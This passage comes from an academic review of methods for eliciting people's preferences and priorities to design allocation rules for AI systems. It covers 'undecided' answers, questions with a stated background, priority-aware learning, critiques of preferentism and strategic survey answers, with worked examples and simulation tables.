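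Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking people twice with an "undecided" option also shows whether some people are consistently more undecided than others, and whether those people lean to one side when they do choose. For the split over A and B, this could distinguish a population in which everyone is occasionally torn from one in which a few people always are. People who don't care would still choose "undecided" along with those who are torn. Eliaz and Ok's test, which adds an improved version of one patient, could help separate the two groups.

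## Questions that reveal more than a forced comparison

A designer asks the people of five towns who should get each of the two goods, a or b, and finds an even split over both goods in every town. (The towns are an invented example, not one from the literature.) Yet the towns want very different rules:

- In Town A, half the people want aa and half want bb.
- In Town B, half want ab and half want ba.
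- In Town C, a quarter want each of the four rules.
- In Town D, everyone is an egalitarian who wants each recipient to get one good, and who tosses a coin when asked about either good alone.
- In Town E, nobody cares, and everyone tosses a coin.

Suppose the designer sees only the even splits and tosses a coin for each good. Half the time, both goods will go to the same recipient. That would still give half of Town A its favourite rule, and nobody in Town E would mind, but everyone in Town D would be disappointed.

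Other questions bring out the differences:

| Town | Gives both goods to the same recipient | Same answer when asked twice about one good | Says the best rule is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| E | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the designer asks each person about both goods and links the answers, she can pick out Towns A and B. Repeating a question then distinguishes Town C, where people have firm wishes, from D and E, where they toss a coin. But no number of these local questions distinguishes D from E. An egalitarian who has no idea what will happen to the other good has no more reason to favour a than someone who doesn't care. Graded answers wouldn't help, since neither person leans towards either option. To tell them apart, the designer has to ask whether the best rule is balanced or lopsided.

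That question alone can't distinguish all five towns, because B and D give the same answer to it, as do C and E. Combined with a repeated question, it identifies all five, and the designer no longer needs to ask about both goods.

These figures assume that the egalitarians toss a fresh coin every time. If they remembered giving the first good to a and gave the second to b to make up for it, Town D would look like Town B. Asking about the first good again on another day would tell the two towns apart.

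### Letting people say they are undecided

The smallest change a designer can make to a forced comparison is to add an "undecided" option. Flanigan and Si simulated how much this could speed up learning. As in their simulation of forced answers, the people had priorities over five features and the learner chose informative questions, but this time the learner stopped after 100 questions. Flanigan and Si measured the error by adding up how far each learned weight was from the true one. The largest possible total is 2.

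With both thresholds for indecision at 0.4, they found:

| Answers the learner used | Error after 100 questions | Average regret after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, conflict and indifference | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Decisions only, with undecided answers dropped | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The learner that used reports of indecision brought its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. Flanigan and Si think a few tens of comparisons per person are realistic in a survey, while hundreds would be a burden.

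The ideal forced answers came from simulated people who followed the Bradley-Terry formula even when torn. Such answers led to negligible error in the earlier simulation, which ran until the estimates settled. This suggests that if people really followed the formula, an "undecided" option would help mainly by reducing the number of questions needed.

Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely sped up the learner. A single "undecided" option worked about as well, and so did a learner that had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights. The distinction can still be useful after learning ends. Flanigan and Si point out that indifference shows where a rule has room for compromise, whereas conflict shows where the moral difficulty lies.

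Discarding undecided answers did badly partly because it wastes questions and partly because it distorts the answers that remain. The doctor whose evidence was 0.45 for one patient and 0.40 for the other, with thresholds of 0.25, reports conflict about 77% of the time. In her remaining answers, she chooses the first patient about 71% of the time, while the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 62%. A learner that fitted the formula to those answers would estimate the difference in scores as 0.09 instead of 0.05, and more answers of the same kind would not correct the error.

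Indecision is informative because it shows how close a person is to a boundary. Suppose two patients differ only in expected benefit, by 0.8, and benefit has an unknown weight w between 0 and 1. The total evidence is 0.8w, so with a threshold of 0.4 the person is undecided exactly when w is below 0.5. If she isn't undecided, a pair that differs by 0.53 tests whether w is below 0.75. Each answer halves the range of possible weights. A forced choice between the first two patients would tell the learner very little, because at any weight close to 0.5 she would nearly always choose the patient who would benefit more.

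This example also points to a weakness in the simulation. Flanigan and Si add noise to the boundary between conflict and decision, but not to the boundary of indifference. Their simulated people therefore never make a mistake about whether they care, whereas real people would sometimes say they didn't care when they did. The learner can thus search for the weights with error-free answers, which probably explains some of the advantage.

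A threshold of 0.4 also makes people very undecided. If one patient were better than another by 0.39 on every feature, the simulated person would still be indifferent. With random features, she would be indifferent between the patients in about two thirds of all pairs, before counting conflict. The people McElfresh and colleagues studied chose a coin toss in only about 30% of answers. Flanigan and Si found that the gap in average regret widened as people became more undecided, so the gain for real respondents may be smaller than these figures suggest. But in the most severe setting, where people were undecided about nearly everything, the ideal forced answers did better.

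The gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the random draws. Ideal forced answers don't depend on the thresholds, so chance presumably explains why their average regret after 25 questions was 1.2% in the runs with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.8% in the runs at 0.6. That difference is small compared with the gap between either figure and 0.03%, the average regret in both settings for the learner that used indecision.

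Flanigan and Si also acknowledge that their simulated people report indecision honestly, apart from the noise, while real people might choose "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking. A learner would then wrongly treat tiredness as evidence about their weights. It could correct for steady overuse of the option by estimating a higher threshold, but overuse that grew during the survey would be harder to correct for. They add that the benefit may be smaller when the learner can't choose its questions, since random questions may produce fewer informative reports of indecision.

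### Can a report of conflict expose a hidden priority?

Reports of indecision could expose the perfectly inseparable priorities that forced answers hide, depending on how a person combines the possible background rules. We can work this out from Flanigan and Si's definitions.

Take the sister, who gives a weight of 0.7 to egalitarianism and 0.3 to her brother, a. Set both thresholds at 0.25 and ask her who should get the first good:

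| How she combines background rules | Evidence for a | Evidence for b | Total | Difference | Her report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Indifference |
| Most favourable to each outcome | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.55 | 0.15 | Conflict |
| Least favourable to each outcome | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Indifference |

If she averages, her egalitarianism cancels out and the total is below the threshold, so she says she doesn't care, although she cares a great deal about how the goods are shared. If she instead judges each outcome by the background rule most favourable to it, she reports conflict.

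The same is true of the coin tossers. If the egalitarians in Town D average over background rules, they report indifference, just like the people in Town E. If they consider the most favourable background for each outcome, they report conflict, so the designer can tell the towns apart without asking about whole rules.

However, a report of conflict shows only that the person has some reason to favor each side. A man with no egalitarian priority might be loyal to both recipients, with a weight of 0.55 on a's interest and 0.45 on b's. His evidence for a and b is in almost the same proportion as the sister's 0.85 and 0.70, so with a higher β and a lower threshold for indifference, he would give practically the same reports as she does, equally often. Yet his best rule is aa, by a narrow margin, while hers is a balanced one.

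The averaging sister is just as easy to mistake for a person with different preferences. With β = 10, she reports exactly what a person who cared only about a would report with β = 3 and an indifference threshold of 0.83. A learner that didn't know the thresholds couldn't detect her egalitarianism.

Reports of conflict may indicate that a learner's list of priorities is incomplete, but they don't identify what is missing. The learner could estimate the weight on egalitarianism from these reports if it already knew the sister's priorities and thresholds, and that she was thinking of the most favourable backgrounds.

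### Asking about whole rules

A designer can remove the guesswork by stating the background in the question. "If b gets the second good, who should get the first?" compares the rule ab with bb, and "If a gets the second good, who should get the first?" compares aa with ba.

Suppose the sister answers by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 2. When b gets the second good, both her priorities favour giving the first to a, with total evidence of 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. When a gets the second good, her priorities conflict, and the net evidence favours b by 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. She therefore chooses a about 85% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second.

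The learner can work backwards from those percentages, whose log odds are 1.7 and −1.1. Half the gap between them is 1.4, which is β times the evidence from egalitarianism. Half their sum is 0.3, which is β times the evidence from loyalty. Since one good raises the value of the loyalty priority by only half a point, the learner doubles 0.3 to 0.6, so the weights are in the ratio 1.4 to 0.6, or 0.7 to 0.3. Without knowing β, the learner has used two questions with a stated background to recover a weight that no number of ordinary local comparisons could reveal.

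With thousands of cases, nobody could read a full description of the background, so the designer can instead describe each rule by its overall results. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how Bertsimas and colleagues did this with rules for sharing donated livers. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ.

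Bertsimas and colleagues used historical records from the American transplant registry to simulate hundreds of allocation rules of seven types. One rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. For each rule, they recorded total deaths, how much access varied between regions, how far the organs travelled, and how transplants were distributed by severity of illness. They identified the rules on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative was better in one respect without being worse in another, and left policymakers to choose among them.

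Once the description includes variation between regions, choosing between two rules is formally like choosing between two patients with four features. A learner can then use the methods for weighted features to estimate how much each result matters. Flanigan and Si make a related point about research by Enrico Liscio, Luciano Siebert and colleagues, in which people choose directly from a few policies. Inseparability can't arise there because people are judging the same options the designer has to choose between.

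The drawback is that people can choose only from the rules and results that the researchers thought to include. Four numbers might not show that a rule treats two similar patients differently. And hundreds of rules are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so people may choose the best of a set that contains nothing they really want.

People can also find two whole rules hard to compare. Suppose an official prefers neither rule P, which leads to fewer deaths, nor rule Q, which treats regions more equally. Offering her a slightly better version of P, as in Eliaz and Ok's test, would show whether she considers the two rules equally good or is torn between them. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test.

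The Pareto frontier can't make this distinction because, as Wang points out, two options can both be on it whether a person is indifferent between them, torn between them, or clearly prefers one. A single weighted score can't make it either, since any two scores are either equal or ranked. Wang also argues that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, without learning new facts. If that is right, an official torn between P and Q may need time and discussion more than another round of survey questions.

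### Asking for priorities in words

Designers would know which whole-rule questions to ask if they knew what people cared about. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly, before and during the comparisons, an approach they call priority-aware learning. The learner first asks a person to describe how the rule should and shouldn't behave. It turns each priority she mentions into a function that scores whole rules, then asks her for comparisons and the reasons behind them. If a reason brings up a new priority, the learner adds it to the list and reinterprets her earlier answers.

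Knowing the functions changes what we can infer from an answer. Suppose the official who wants a to get 60% of the goods also has a friend at b and wants b to get as much as possible. She gives weight w to the 60% target and 1 − w to helping her friend. If she averages over background rules, the target favours a by 0.20 for each good, and the wish to help her friend favours b by 0.50.

Suppose that, ignoring noise, she chooses a for the first good. Then 0.20w must be greater than 0.50(1 − w), so w is above 0.71. For all such weights, a balanced rule has the highest weighted sum. A learner given her priorities can therefore choose a balanced rule after one answer, instead of giving both goods to a.

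This still doesn't reveal the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority. But if the sister has said that nobody should go without, the learner knows that her local answers are incomplete and can state a background when asking her the questions.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that turning words into functions is difficult. "Nobody should go without" could mean that the smaller share should be as large as possible, or only that each recipient should get something. The two readings agree when there are two goods to divide, but with ten, a split of nine and one scores 0.2 out of 1 on the first reading and 1 on the second. The sister may not know which she means until someone shows her that split.

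The reading of a priority can also determine whether local answers are useful. Flanigan and Si give two versions of "save the most people". One scores a rule by the share of cases in which it spares the larger group, while the other scores it 1 if it does so in every case and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 20 cases with two outcomes each. On the first version, choosing the larger group in one case always gains 1/20. On the all-or-nothing version, it gains 1 if the rule also spares the larger group in the other 19 cases, and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over all background rules, the gain is 1/524,288. A person could therefore give the all-or-nothing version nearly all her weight, and her local answers would hardly show it.

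Flanigan and Si reply that probably no one has exact values for so many rules, and that even a rough set of stated priorities may be more faithful than a score that can't represent some priorities at all. They suggest that a learner should consider several readings and ask for clarification when the choice between them would affect the decision. Their reply is persuasive for the sister, since either reading is closer to her view than the rule aa. It is less persuasive for the all-or-nothing priority, where picking the wrong version could make the learner misjudge its weight by a factor of thousands.

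People may also leave things out. Flanigan and Si assume that the most important priorities will come up first, but someone who favours her brother may be reluctant to say so. One tradition in the psychological research they review holds that people often judge by quick intuition and supply reasons afterwards. If so, the stated priorities might not be what produced the answers. Comparisons provide a partial check. If no weights on the stated priorities fit a person's answers well, she has probably left something out, or the learner has misunderstood her.

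This is still a proposal, and Flanigan and Si say that empirical study is needed on how to elicit the priorities. For group deliberation, they suggest using a language model only to help each participant state her priorities, and keeping those priorities and their weights in a separate model that she can inspect and correct. If the language model instead inferred people's values implicitly, nobody could check the result. Participants in the food-donation study already had something similar, since they could set the points for each feature themselves, but they could only use features from the designers' list.

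### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Better questions would not satisfy critics who think designers shouldn't try to match people's preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize what they call the preferentist approach, which represents human values as preferences and tries to build AI systems that satisfy them. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference reflects what matters to someone but leaves out much of why it matters. Preferences also change over time and with context, and some values may not fit on one scale.

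They propose that a system should instead follow normative standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on those standards. They think learning a score from people's choices suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

The sister, for example, gives a weight of 0.3 to her brother's interest, and a perfect learner would discover this and build it into the rule. That may be what she wants when she is dividing her own belongings, but if she is helping to write a hospital's rule, hardly anyone would accept loyalty to her brother as a reason, however precisely its weight was learned. A designer would do better to ask her what an organ allocator should take into account than to ask whom she would choose.

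Flanigan and Si's model addresses some of these criticisms. It keeps a person's priorities separate, allows them to conflict, and describes them in terms the person can recognize. But each priority is still a complete ranking of rules, and the model does not indicate whether that priority is a legitimate basis for the decision.

However, even when people agree on standards, we still need to ask them about trade-offs. Stakeholders may agree that an organ allocator should save lives and treat regions fairly, yet still have to decide how many additional deaths they would accept for a given gain in fairness. They may disagree, and each may be torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own alternatives to aggregating preferences include ways of eliciting people's normative judgments. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to asking "which do you prefer?" than to asking people questions at all. Their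 paper is deliberately broad, and they don't claim to argue decisively for any one of its theses.

### Burden, comprehension and strategic answers

An "undecided" option adds no questions and needs no explanation, and a repeated question is just as easy to understand. Questions with a stated background take longer to read, and an interview about priorities takes much longer. A designer with half an hour of each person's time might therefore ask about two dozen comparisons with an "undecided" option, then one or two questions about whole rules, chosen to cover the priorities most likely to be missing.

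The main difficulty with whole rules is understanding them. Most people can picture two kidney patients, but few could say what a 10% fall in the regional variance of access would mean for anyone, so they may respond to whichever number looks largest. In the food-donation study, Lee and colleagues addressed this by showing participants examples of the decisions each model would make. Examples help people see what a rule does, but a handful may not show its overall pattern, which is what the question is about.

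Flanigan and Si cite work by Paul Slovic, Amos Tversky and others suggesting that people's trade-offs can also change with the way researchers ask about them. If someone favours *a* in single cases and a balanced rule overall, she may have an inseparable priority, or she may weigh things differently when she reads about totals. Questions with a stated background can help distinguish these explanations because they keep the form of a single case. If her answer about the first good reverses when the designer changes who gets the second, the background is affecting her judgment.

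A person has little reason to answer strategically when the rule will serve only her. In a group, she may have good reason to, because exaggerating her preferences can bring the group's averaged weights closer to her own, as Feffer and colleagues showed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include this kind of incentive among their objections to optimizing aggregate preferences.

Forced comparisons are open to the same exaggeration, but an "undecided" option gives people another way to lose influence by being honest. Suppose someone gives expected benefit a weight of 0.6 and is torn over many pairs. If she admits this, the learner will correctly place her near the middle, while someone who hides every doubt will pull the average further towards his own side. Asking people to state their priorities in words may discourage some of this, since telling a committee that you want your brother to have the kidney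 is awkward. But people may also learn to present a private interest as a principle, such as priority for patients in the brother's district.
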